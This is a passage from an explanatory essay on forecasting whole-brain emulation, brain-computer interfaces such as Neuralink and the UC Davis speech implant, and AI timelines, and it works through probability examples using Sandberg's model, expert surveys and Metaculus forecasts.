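| Someone can scan a whole human brain in the detail required | 0.5 | 0.8 |
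| Researchers can work out from the scan how each connection behaves | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Someone pays for the project and has the computers to run it | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.31 |

Multiplying the chances in the middle column gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, so that learning that one holds tells you nothing about the others. Here they clearly aren't. If a simple model is enough, the scan can be coarser, there are fewer properties to infer, and the computers can be smaller. The right formula uses the chance of each condition given the ones before it:

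P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

The chances in the right-hand column give 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31, so the same four conditions are now more than three times as likely to all be true.

The two columns also constrain each other. Scanning has a 0.5 chance overall and a 0.8 chance if a simple model is enough. Let x be its chance if a simple model is not enough. Then

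0.5 = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × x,

so x is 0.05. A forecaster who accepts both columns must believe that a sufficiently detailed scan is very unlikely if brains turn out to be complicated. Anyone who thinks the chance would still be 0.3 has to raise the overall figure for scanning from 0.5 to 0.6.

Without information about how the conditions are related, we can learn very little from the middle column. The chance that all four hold could be anywhere from zero to 0.5, which is the chance of the least likely condition.

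### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into stages, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

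One result can't show that 2 percent was wrong, but the reasoning has a flaw. A candidate who has survived three stages is stronger than Silver thought, and should get better than even odds at the fourth. Yudkowsky thinks that people rarely adjust fully for this, even when they know they should. They are also reluctant to give any stage a probability as high as 98 percent, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate. And they forget that an event can happen without passing through the stages they listed.

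All three mistakes are easy to make when forecasting emulation. If someone has spent billions of dollars to scan a whole human brain by 2080, the sponsors probably had good reason to think they could use the scan. A forecaster who requires a scan by electron microscope will leave out cases where expansion microscopy works instead, so it is safer to require a result, such as a whole-brain scan, than a particular method.

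Leaving stages out is the opposite mistake, and it makes the estimate too high. The four conditions above don't cover whether the preserved brain still contains what made the person who they were, or whether anyone volunteers and the law allows it. If each of these two requirements has a 0.7 chance given everything else, the 31 percent falls to about 15 percent. Koene's complaint about the 2008 roadmap was also that it neglected a stage, and the worm example suggests that this stage may be the hardest.

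Multiplying the odds of each component doesn't settle how likely emulation is either. Sandberg and Bostrom divide emulation into 20 capabilities, from handling tissue to simulating the surroundings. If each had an independent 95 percent chance, the chance of achieving all 20 would be only 36 percent. But Sandberg and Bostrom also point out that many of these technologies develop together, since better microscopes create demand for better image software, and that other industries fund several of them anyway.

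The number of stages shouldn't affect the overall estimate much, provided each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Forecasters can check this by splitting a stage in two and estimating again. If the overall estimate drops sharply, they have probably either failed to adjust the later probabilities or noticed a problem they missed when they treated the stage as one step.

### The origin of "50 percent by 2064"

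The forecast of a 50 percent chance of human brain emulation by 2064 turns up repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted by language models and checked by researchers, credits it to the 2008 roadmap. But the roadmap's forecasts of computing power give the earliest years in which emulation might be affordable, not probabilities. The likelier source is *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), which gives the same figure.

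A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures. In each one, the program chose:

- a level of detail, usually close to level 5, which determines the computing power required
- a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion
- a future path for the price of computing, fitted to past data and eventually levelling off
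- a year within the next 30 in which serious work on scanning begins, and a further delay, typically about ten years, before it succeeds
- a much more uncertain delay, with a spread of 30 years, before neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model

Emulation arrives when the last of its three requirements (computing, scanning and neuroscience) is ready. If each requirement independently had a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be only 12.5 percent. For that combined chance to reach 50 percent, each requirement would need a chance of about 79 percent.

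In Sandberg's main version, computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the futures where emulation succeeded, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Today's evidence points more towards neuroscience as the last to arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations using very simple neurons, run on large clusters of graphics chips, already approach the size of a human brain, but nobody can reliably infer function from structure.

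Sandberg also tried different assumptions about the price of computing:

| Assumption about computing | Futures that never have enough | 25 percent year | 50 percent year | 75 percent year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main data, levelling off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Older data, levelling off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | none | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, criticised an early version of the model for assuming that the price of computing would soon stop falling for good. He found it very implausible that manufactured computers would always be more expensive than brains. The model's budget also never grows, as though economic growth had ended. But when Sandberg removed the price floor, the median forecast date became 51 years later. The levelling-off curves had reflected the rapid progress after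 2000, while the exponential curve followed the slower average of the whole record. Hanson may well be right about the floor, but removing it doesn't necessarily make the forecast earlier.

Sandberg gives a 50 percent chance of emulation by 2064 if it ever arrives. People who quote the date usually leave out that condition, which is the most important one. The years in the table exclude futures in which there is never enough computing power. Including those futures lowers the chance by 2064 from 50 to 40 percent in the main version, and the chance by 2059 from 50 to about 25 percent with the older data.

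Even these figures hold only if neuroscientists can eventually turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg says the chance of this can't be estimated, so he leaves it out. His model therefore estimates when emulation would arrive, but is little help in judging whether it ever will. If you put the chance that neuroscientists ever succeed at 50 percent, the 40 percent figure falls to 20 percent.

Schons's estimate has a similar condition. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Schons tentatively guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but only if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. Schons adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

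Sandberg warns readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses. Its advantage is that anyone can replace a guess and see how the results change. *What are memories made of?* surveyed neuroscientists, who could answer "never", so their estimates account for the possibility that emulation will never exist. The median year by which they gave human emulation an even chance was 2125.

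## Brain implants: how much existing technology counts as merging

Some people already live with brain implants, though nobody has emulated a human brain. In 1964, RAND panels tried to predict when a link between brain and computer would let a person "extend his intelligence by direct electromechanical interaction". Constantin reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) that Will Biederman, who developed the chip for Neuralink's first implants, estimates that around one hundred people have implanted brain-computer interfaces. Whether any of these implants fulfils the prediction depends on what "extend his intelligence" means.

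### How an implant turns nerve signals into words

An implant can restore speech because a paralysed person's brain still sends commands to the muscles, even though the muscles no longer obey. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and by the age of 45 he was paralysed and very hard to understand. In the summer of 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The team at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis), Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the steps from an attempt to speak to a sentence on a screen:

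1. Each electrode measures the voltage around its tip. When a nearby neuron fires, the voltage briefly dips. The computer records a spike whenever the dip exceeds 4.5 times the signal's usual size.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer summarises the activity in 512 numbers, two for each electrode. One is the count of spikes and the other is the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes occur.
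3. A decoder, which is a trained neural network, turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English. It learned from sentences that Harrell had read from a screen or had confirmed as correct.
4. Language models pick the likeliest words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on the screen, and a synthetic copy of Harrell's voice from before his illness can read them aloud.

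The same electrodes also control a cursor. Harrell imagines moving his hand, and a second decoder estimates the direction and speed he intends. In Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he also needed a mouse so that he could work independently.

None of this technology reads thoughts in the everyday sense. Harrell has to try to speak, which he now does by mouthing the words silently. The language models also fill in plausible words, so a wrong sentence can still be good English. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct".

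### Two years at home

Harrell has used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and has kept a full-time job. He has produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. Without the implant, he managed 6.8 words a minute through an expert interpreter and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

In tests where Harrell repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, it got 96.5 percent right at about 50 words a minute. At home, by his own ratings, 53 percent of sentences came out perfectly, he corrected another 13 percent, 26 percent were mostly right, and 8 percent were wrong.

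The 99 percent is the share of words that were right and the 53 percent is the share of sentences that were perfect, so the two figures are closer than they look. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word independently had a 99 percent chance of being right, about 90 percent of such sentences would be perfect. A rate of 53 percent implies a chance of about 94 percent per word. The device is therefore less accurate in conversation than in tests, as Card and colleagues acknowledge, but Harrell still prefers it to everything else he has tried.

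He is only one patient, though. Wires run through his skin to a cart carrying four computers. His carers need about 20 minutes a day to set up the system, and he can't take it out of the house. After 19 months, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes. Another person with ALS used a simpler implant at home for around seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

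### What Neuralink has done and what it has promised

Neuralink's implant is wireless and sits entirely under the skin, so it needs no cart and no plug in the head. By late November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials, and American regulators had allowed the company to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A company can use the results of a pivotal trial to apply for permission to sell a device. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

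Neuralink says that one participant has controlled a cursor at more than 10 bits per second, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse (Tesla North, *From Paralysis to Neuroscience*, 2026). In March 2026 the company showed a man with ALS, Kenneth Shock, producing audible words without speaking. Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, notes that it has not published peer-reviewed data on accuracy. Neuralink's speech work is therefore still a demonstration, while UC Davis has published results from two years of daily use.

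Neuralink's trials have progressed much more slowly than promised. In June 2025 Musk said that the first implants to restore sight would come in "the next six to 12 months", but AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found in October 2026 that the company had still not announced one. Delgado (2026) reports in *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk* ("Neuralink nears one of Elon Musk's greatest dreams") that Musk again said in early December that the first was close. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* reports that Musk also announced "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. The number of participants then rose from 21 to just over 30.

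Delays of a year or so are weak evidence about whether these things will ever happen. But some of the promises go beyond treatment. Neuralink eventually wants to give people better than natural vision, and Contrary Research, in a profile of the company for investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for mental or physical enhancement. The company's current trials are meant to help people with paralysis or lost speech and are not designed to test either idea.

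### Devices for people who don't need surgery

Brain surgery carries risks, including infection and bleeding, that a person who cannot speak may reasonably accept to gain a voice, but a healthy person would be taking them for something a keyboard already provides. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) points out that every thread Neuralink inserts also displaces some brain tissue. The patent describes one way to avoid this, in which neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it, though that would still require surgery.

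Merge Labs, a start-up backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is working on an interface that uses ultrasound. Its rival Bridge Neurotech, which Biederman founded, aims to read brain activity through the skull with a wearable ultrasound device. The company is recruiting healthy volunteers for its first human study, in which they will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. Ultrasound of this kind detects changes in blood flow, which lag behind the firing of neurons, so it is unlikely to be as fast as electrodes.

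Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, proposes a cap of magnetic coils that would control nanoparticles in the brain to stimulate neurons and read their activity. Oreskovic reports that the cap shown in September was a non-working mock-up, and that the company wants to sell to patients first and ordinary consumers later. If any of these devices succeeds, surgery could stop being an obstacle for healthy users. So far, no evidence in humans shows that they can do what Harrell's implant does.

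### Which gaps have shrunk

Bits per second measure how fast a person can communicate through a device. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square out of 196 conveys log₂ 196, or about 7.6 bits. Harrell's cursor reached 2.9 bits per second on a grid of that size, or roughly one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three users of an earlier implant reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Neuralink's figure of more than 10 would mean that its best user can communicate as fast as someone using an ordinary mouse.

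But an implant doesn't always beat simpler equipment. On a grid with 36 larger squares instead of 196, a camera that followed Harrell's eyes reached 2.6 bits per second, while the implant reached 1.7. On the 196-square grid, the camera reached only 0.8.

Harrell's speech implant conveys at most about 16 bits per second. That would be the rate at 56 words a minute if all 125,000 words were equally likely, with each carrying about 17 bits. Real sentences are far more predictable, so the true figure is lower. Healthy people talk at around 150 words a minute, nearly three times as fast as Harrell. An earlier implant at Stanford had already reached 62 words a minute, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*, so the main advance at UC Davis was reliable use at home.

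| What merging might require | State of the technology in 2026 | Has the gap shrunk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling a cursor as fast as a healthy person | Neuralink says its best user has done so | Almost closed |
| Speaking as fast as a healthy person | 56 words a minute, against about 150 | Yes, by a lot |
| Working for years without researchers present | One speech patient for nearly two years | Yes |
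| Writing sights and sounds to the nervous system | Implants restore some hearing and sight | Somewhat |
| Writing ideas or knowledge to the brain | Nobody knows how | Hardly |
| Making healthy people think better | No implant has done this | No |
| Being safe enough for healthy people | Implants still need brain surgery | Hardly |

Reading brain signals faster does not close the gaps in the lower half of the table. Paradromics, another implant company, reports more than 200 bits per second in its own benchmark tests, which were not a clinical trial. Even if a patient could use all of that speed, the implant would still only carry information out of the brain. Harrell gets the computer's answers by looking at a screen, as people without implants do.

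Musk and Kurzweil reasonably argue that slow communication limits what people can do with AI. Someone who could put a question to a computer as fast as they thought of it would save time. But fast typists aren't noticeably more intelligent than slow ones, which suggests that output speed doesn't limit most thinking. To extend thought, a computer would have to return its results in a form that the rest of the brain could use the way it uses its own memories.

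Existing devices that write to the nervous system don't come close to this. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp won approval in July 2026 to sell in Europe an eye implant that restores some vision to blind people. Neuralink's planned sight implant would stimulate the visual cortex directly, and Musk expects the first images to resemble an early Atari game. In both cases, engineers know roughly which spot in the visual system corresponds to which spot in the scene. They have no such map for a fact about chemistry or a step in an argument, for much the same reason that researchers can't yet turn a wiring map into a working brain.

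### Whether the merge has already begun

Some people think merging doesn't require an implant. Altman said in 2016 that "the merge has begun", and suggested that it might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. The philosopher Émile Torres, who strongly opposes Altman's vision, agrees that it has started. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, argues that people have been combining themselves with technology since *Homo habilis* made stone tools, and that we now rely on our phones to remember our friends' numbers. Torres writes that students have gone further by handing over critical thinking, and that if AI suddenly became unavailable, they might experience the loss as a serious but reversible form of brain damage.

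Chalmers and Andy Clark made a respectable philosophical argument for this in 1998. They described a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it constantly, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it serves as his memory. If they are right, whether a tool is inside the skull matters less than how a person uses it, and a chatbot that someone relies on all day could count as part of that person's mind.

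Torres's evidence shows that AI use is widespread, but not that AI has become part of anyone's mind. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, and two thirds raised their hands. But they could all have been thinking of the same few classmates. A better test would be to take chatbots away from students who rely on them and measure how much worse they do than similar students who never have. Even a large gap would show only that the students depended on chatbots, not that they had become more intelligent.

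The more serious problem for a forecaster is that this use of the word makes the prediction impossible to falsify. If using a stone scraper counts as merging with technology, humans merged with it more than two million years ago. Torres partly avoids this problem by distinguishing technologies that improve human life from those that would replace humans with digital beings, and treats chatbots as a small step towards the second. But the claim that the merge "has begun" is still compatible with every possible outcome, including one in which nobody ever uploads a mind or enhances a brain.

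This matters less for Torres's purpose, which is to persuade people to resist. A warning can be useful long before anyone can say whether the feared event has occurred, but it can't also be evidence that the old predictions came true.

### Three verdicts on the 1964 prediction

The RAND wording requires a direct link to the brain, which rules out chatbots and stone tools. It does not specify what counts as extending intelligence, and three readings give different answers about whether existing brain implants count as merging.

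| Reading | What has to be true | Verdict in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | A direct link lets someone use a computer for mental work that their body would otherwise prevent | True since 2006 at the latest |
| Middle | A direct link lets someone do more intellectual work than they could with the best aid that needs no implant | True of Harrell, but open to dispute |
| Strict | A direct link improves a healthy person's memory, reasoning or learning beyond what that person can do with an ordinary computer | False |

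In 2006, the BrainGate research group reported that people with paralysis could control a cursor through an implant, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. On the loose reading, this fulfilled the prediction before both panels' median dates, 2010 and 2020, so a generous judge could call the experts too cautious.

Harrell meets the middle reading because he communicates about eight times as fast with his implant as he could by any other means, and uses it to do a full-time job. Someone could object that he was just as intelligent before the operation and only lacked a way to express it. The answer depends on whether intelligence means what a person can think or what a person can get done by thinking.

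No implant has met the strict reading. Researchers have raised some epilepsy patients' scores on memory tests by stimulating their brains at chosen moments, but those patients were not healthy, and nobody compared the gain with what a notebook or a phone would have given them. The strict reading is also the most natural one, because "extend" suggests going beyond what a person already had, and "man" in the original item meant people in general. By that standard, both medians were too early.

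Suppose someone now asks you whether the same sentence will be true at the end of 2045, and you don't know how the judge will read it. You give the loose reading a 40 percent chance of being used, and the other two 30 percent each. You count the first two as already true and give the strict version a 5 percent chance. Your forecast should be

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715,

or about 72 percent. If you then learn that the judge is 90 percent likely to use the strict reading, it drops to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 15 percent. You have learned nothing about brains or electrodes in the meantime. Two forecasters who published these numbers would seem to disagree about the future of technology, when they disagree only about the judge.

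### Criteria that a stranger could apply

A usable question would be whether a direct brain link will have extended healthy people's intelligence by the end of 2045. The answer is yes if a peer-reviewed study published by 31 December 2045 meets all of these conditions, and no otherwise:

1. At least 30 adults took part, and doctors with no financial tie to the device's maker found no illness or injury that affected their thinking, senses or movement.
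2. Each participant used a device that exchanged signals with the brain without going through the eyes, ears, skin or muscles. It did not have to involve surgery.
3. Before the study began, the researchers published their choice of three timed tests, covering memory, reasoning and the learning of new material.
4. Every participant took two equivalent versions of each test in random order, one with the device on and one with it off. With the device off, they could use the same software through an ordinary screen, keyboard and microphone.
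5. With the ordinary computer, participants averaged between 30 and 70 percent on each test.
6. With the device on, the average score on each test was higher by at least one standard deviation of the ordinary-computer scores, which on an IQ test would be 15 points.
7. The gain was still there a year later.

The fourth condition is the most important. Anyone with a current AI model could do extremely well on many reasoning tests, so a device that merely connected a person to one would make that person look like a genius. The device should therefore be compared with the same AI on a screen. The fifth condition is needed because if the software could answer every question, people would score almost perfectly with either the device or the screen, and no device could show a gain. The tests therefore have to be fast enough, or depend enough on the person's own judgement, that a computer on the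 desk isn't enough.

Gordon and Helmer would probably have found this list too legalistic for a questionnaire. The answer would also be no if two people managed the remarkable feat of sharing a memory directly but scored no better on tests, so a forecaster who cared about that possibility would need to write a separate question. The list's advantage is that someone who had never heard of Neuralink could read the study and give the same verdict as an enthusiast.

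The probability should be lower than the 5 percent that the base-rate method gave for any implant that extends intelligence by 2045. Even if such a device existed, its makers might not have tested it in this way, or the gain might be too small to qualify. If there were an even chance that a published study would satisfy every condition, the forecast would be about 2.5 percent.

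## Forecasts of mind uploading when AI may come first

The forecasting website Metaculus lets anyone enter a probability or a date and combines the answers. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) records that in late 2025 users gave emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. They also gave 2073 as the median date for the first full emulation of a human brain. That date is within the lifetime of today's children, although the 1 percent alone might suggest that forecasters had given up on uploading. Whether the two forecasts are consistent depends on when AI arrives and how it affects brain research afterwards.

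### A survey about digital minds

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly philosophers, AI researchers and people who study digital minds. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly. An emulation that behaved exactly like a person would count only if it had feelings. Uploading is only one way these forecasts could come true, because a chatbot with feelings as strong as ours would also count, even if it wasn't a copy of any person.

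| Claim about digital minds | Median probability |
| --- | --- |
| They are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some time | 73% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| Someone will create one by 2040 | 40% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% |
| The first one will come before AGI | 27.5% |

Caviola and Saad report separate answers on whether digital minds will ever be created and when, which the 1964 RAND survey did not. The median answers were a 73 percent chance that digital minds are ever created and a 65 percent chance that they are created by 2100. Dividing these medians gives a chance of roughly 89 percent that digital minds arrive by 2100 if they are ever created. Most of the doubt about this century is therefore doubt that anyone will ever create a digital mind.

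Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, with a median estimate of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems. But when asked what the first digital mind would be, they gave machine learning 50 percent and brain simulation 15 percent. They gave 10 percent to other designs, such as brain-inspired chips, and 20 percent to there never being a digital mind. Their reasons were mostly practical. Machine-learning systems already exist and attract nearly all the funding, while past brain simulation projects have disappointed. One participant thought brain simulations would come first only if work on conscious machine-learning systems stalled.

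The 15 percent is consistent with the 1 percent on Metaculus. AI could reach human level in 2030 without feeling anything, and a brain simulation in 2080 could then be the first digital mind. That outcome would count for brain simulation in the survey but against it on Metaculus. The survey's category also includes simulations of animal brains.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important, and the answers for 2040 support this. The median answer for that year was about 50 percent among both the AI experts and the digital minds researchers, 35 percent among the philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among the professional forecasters. This may be partly because people who find a subject fanciful rarely specialize in it. But the sample included only seven professional forecasters, and Todd found that forecasters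 with excellent records had badly underestimated recent AI progress.

### What the Metaculus forecasts say

The Metaculus question *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* resolves yes if someone creates a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" by directly simulating the brain's wiring, before any other digital system equals or surpasses "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". If neither exists by 1 January 2060, it resolves as ambiguous.

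Until October 2018, the answer would have been no if neither technology arrived by 2060, so a forecaster who expected neither had a good reason to enter a very low number. The present rules remove that reason by making the forecast conditional on at least one of the two arriving in time. The phrase "most or all" is still vague, and a lenient judge might decide that today's AI systems already qualify.

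| Question on Metaculus | Forecast | Forecasters | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will emulation be the first route to human-level digital intelligence? | 1% | 434 | Late 2025 |
| When will someone first emulate a human brain in full? | November 2073 | 173 | Late 2025 |
| Will mind uploading happen before AGI? | 0.5% | 92 | 2026 |
| Will it have happened five years after AGI? | 1% | 76 | Late 2025 |
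| The same | 4.5% | 85 | 2026 |
| When will a developer announce the first general AI? | November 2030 | about 1,900 | 2026 |

The forecast for the first full emulation ranges from January 2042 to 2207. The breakdown in Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019) shows that the ends of such ranges are quartiles, so the forecast gives a one-in-four chance of emulation by January 2042 and a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2207, if at all.

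Even if emulation works, forecasters don't expect many people to use it soon. They estimate that running the first emulation for an hour of subjective time would cost about $7,200. In Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019), the median forecast for the largest number of people uploaded in any five-year period was 82,500, or about one in 100,000 of today's population. The quartiles ranged widely, from a few hundred to more than 15 million.

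### The chance that emulation comes first

A median arrival date of 2073 for emulation and a 1 percent chance that it comes before human-level AI can both be right, because AI could reach human level in 2031 and emulation could follow 42 years later. To see what else follows from these forecasts, suppose that emulation arrives at a constant hazard rate a and human-level AI at a constant hazard rate b. In a short period of length h, the chance of emulation is about ah, the chance of AI is about bh, and the chance that both arrive is small enough to ignore.

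Let P be the chance that emulation comes first. Either it arrives in the short period, or nothing arrives and the race continues exactly as before:

P = ah + (1 − ah − bh) × P.

Subtracting (1 − ah − bh) × P from both sides gives P × (ah + bh) = ah, and so

P = a / (a + b).

If emulation has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving each year and AI has a 15 percent chance, the probability P that emulation comes first is 0.5/15.5, or about 3 percent. Knowing that one of the two arrived before 2060 wouldn't change this, because their relative odds are the same in every period.

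The 15 percent annual rate for AI matches Metaculus reasonably well. It implies a median wait of 4.6 years, to the middle of 2031, a few months after the site's median. But 0.5 percent a year is much too low for the site's emulation forecast, since it would put the median around 2165. The site's median of 2073 requires about 1.5 percent a year, which makes the chance that emulation comes first 1.5/(15 + 1.5), or 9 percent. For that chance to be 1 percent, emulation's rate would have to be about 0.15 percent a year.

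Both forecasts can therefore hold only if the rate for emulation changes over time, for example by rising when human-level AI arrives. If the rate is 0.15 percent a year before then and 1.7 percent afterwards, emulation has a 1 percent chance of coming first and a 50 percent chance of arriving by late 2073. Anyone who accepts both forecasts and expects AI around 2031 is committed to something like this elevenfold increase.

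### What AI could do to the rate

Several participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected AI to speed up brain emulation, and some thought AGI would make any kind of digital mind vastly easier to create. An AI that can do a neuroscientist's job could check wiring maps and work out models of neurons from recordings, two of the slowest parts of the work today.

AI could also remove one of the main reasons to build emulations. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which prompted the Metaculus question, describes an economy in which emulated people do the work because no other kind of human-level AI exists yet. If AI can already do the same work, few employers will pay thousands of dollars an hour for an emulation. People who want to outlive their bodies would still want uploading, but would have to fund its development with little help from industry.

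A catastrophe or a ban could stop emulation altogether. Catastrophe was by far the most common obstacle survey participants mentioned, and its effect grows with time. Suppose that after AI arrives, emulation arrives at a rate of 1.7 percent a year, and a catastrophe or ban that permanently prevents it occurs at a rate of 0.5 percent a year. The same formula gives emulation a 1.7/2.2, or 77 percent, chance of ever arriving. In the other 23 percent of futures, nobody builds an emulation, even though it would have worked.

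A ban's effect on which technology comes first depends on what it covers. A ban that slowed AI and emulation in the same proportion would delay both but leave a/(a + b) unchanged. A ban on advanced AI alone would make emulation more likely to come first. If it held for 30 years and emulation still had a 0.5 percent chance of arriving each year, emulation would have a 14 percent chance of arriving during the ban and about a 17 percent chance of coming first overall. One survey participant thought that emulation could beat AGI only if governments coordinated a ban of this kind.

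The quartiles on Metaculus also suggest that emulation's rate won't stay constant after AI arrives. They imply an average rate of 1.9 percent a year from now until 2042, 1.3 percent from 2042 to 2073, and 0.5 percent from 2073 to 2207. A falling rate makes sense if you are unsure whether emulation will ever arrive, because a long wait makes "never" more likely, as with the 1964 forecasts.

### AI timelines in November 2026

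The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects AI to arrive even sooner than Metaculus does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI better than the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

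Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it used to be, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, they calculate that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent.

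Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave roughly a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave it more than 50 percent in the same discussion, reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep finding ways to improve AI while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence that it can is too weak to justify high confidence, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

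If the rate is constant, a median of 2040 implies a rate of about 5 percent a year, and a 35 percent chance before 2028 implies about 38 percent a year. The table shows the chance that emulation comes first at each of these rates and at 15 percent a year, which roughly matches Metaculus.

| Emulation's rate before AI | AI at 5% a year | AI at 15% a year | AI at 38% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
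| 0.15% a year | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% a year | 9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 1.5% a year | 23% | 9% | 3.8% |

The 5 percent column understates Erdil's forecast for the next few years, since a 20 percent chance before 2029 corresponds to about 11 percent a year. Erdil's forecast combines a substantial chance of an early explosion with a long wait if it doesn't happen. Full automation may also come years after AI first matches human intelligence, and the race depends only on when AI reaches that level. The bottom row is implausible because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so emulation's chance of arriving in the next few years must be far below 1.5 percent a year. Without that row, the table's highest chance of emulation coming first is 9 percent, which falls to about 4 percent if AI's chance is 11 percent a year.

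### Whether 1 percent within five years of AGI is too low

will_aldred (2024) posed the question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* to other Metaculus users. It assumes that AGI arrives before mind uploading, so the forecasts don't address which will come first. Users put the probability at 1 percent in late 2025 and 4.5 percent in 2026.

The first argument that 1 percent is too low is that it leaves little room for AGI to speed up research. At 0.15 percent a year, the rate that fits the race between emulation and AGI, emulation would have about a 0.75 percent chance in five years without any help from AGI. If AGI made research ten times as fast, those five years would contain 50 years' worth of work, and the chance would rise to 7 percent. With a starting rate of 0.5 percent a year, it would rise to 22 percent.

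An acceleration of that size is no longer an eccentric assumption. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that automating AI research will compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Metaculus users seem to expect AGI to bring large medical advances. In late 2025, they gave a 65 percent chance that radical life extension treatment would be widely available five years after AGI.

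The argument for a very low number is that thinking is only part of the work. Researchers will probably want to emulate a mouse before a person, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to map one mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. An earlier estimate was up to 17 years, and the shorter one already relies on three recent breakthroughs. More microscopes would shorten the scanning, but someone has to build them, and an experiment on how a living brain learns takes as long as the animal takes to learn.

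Suppose that emulation needs 50 more years of work at today's pace, of which 60 percent is thinking and 40 percent is laboratory work. If AGI does the thinking a hundred times as fast but can't speed up the laboratory work, the project still takes about 20 years. If it also makes the laboratory work three times as fast, the project takes about seven years, which is still too long to meet the five-year deadline.

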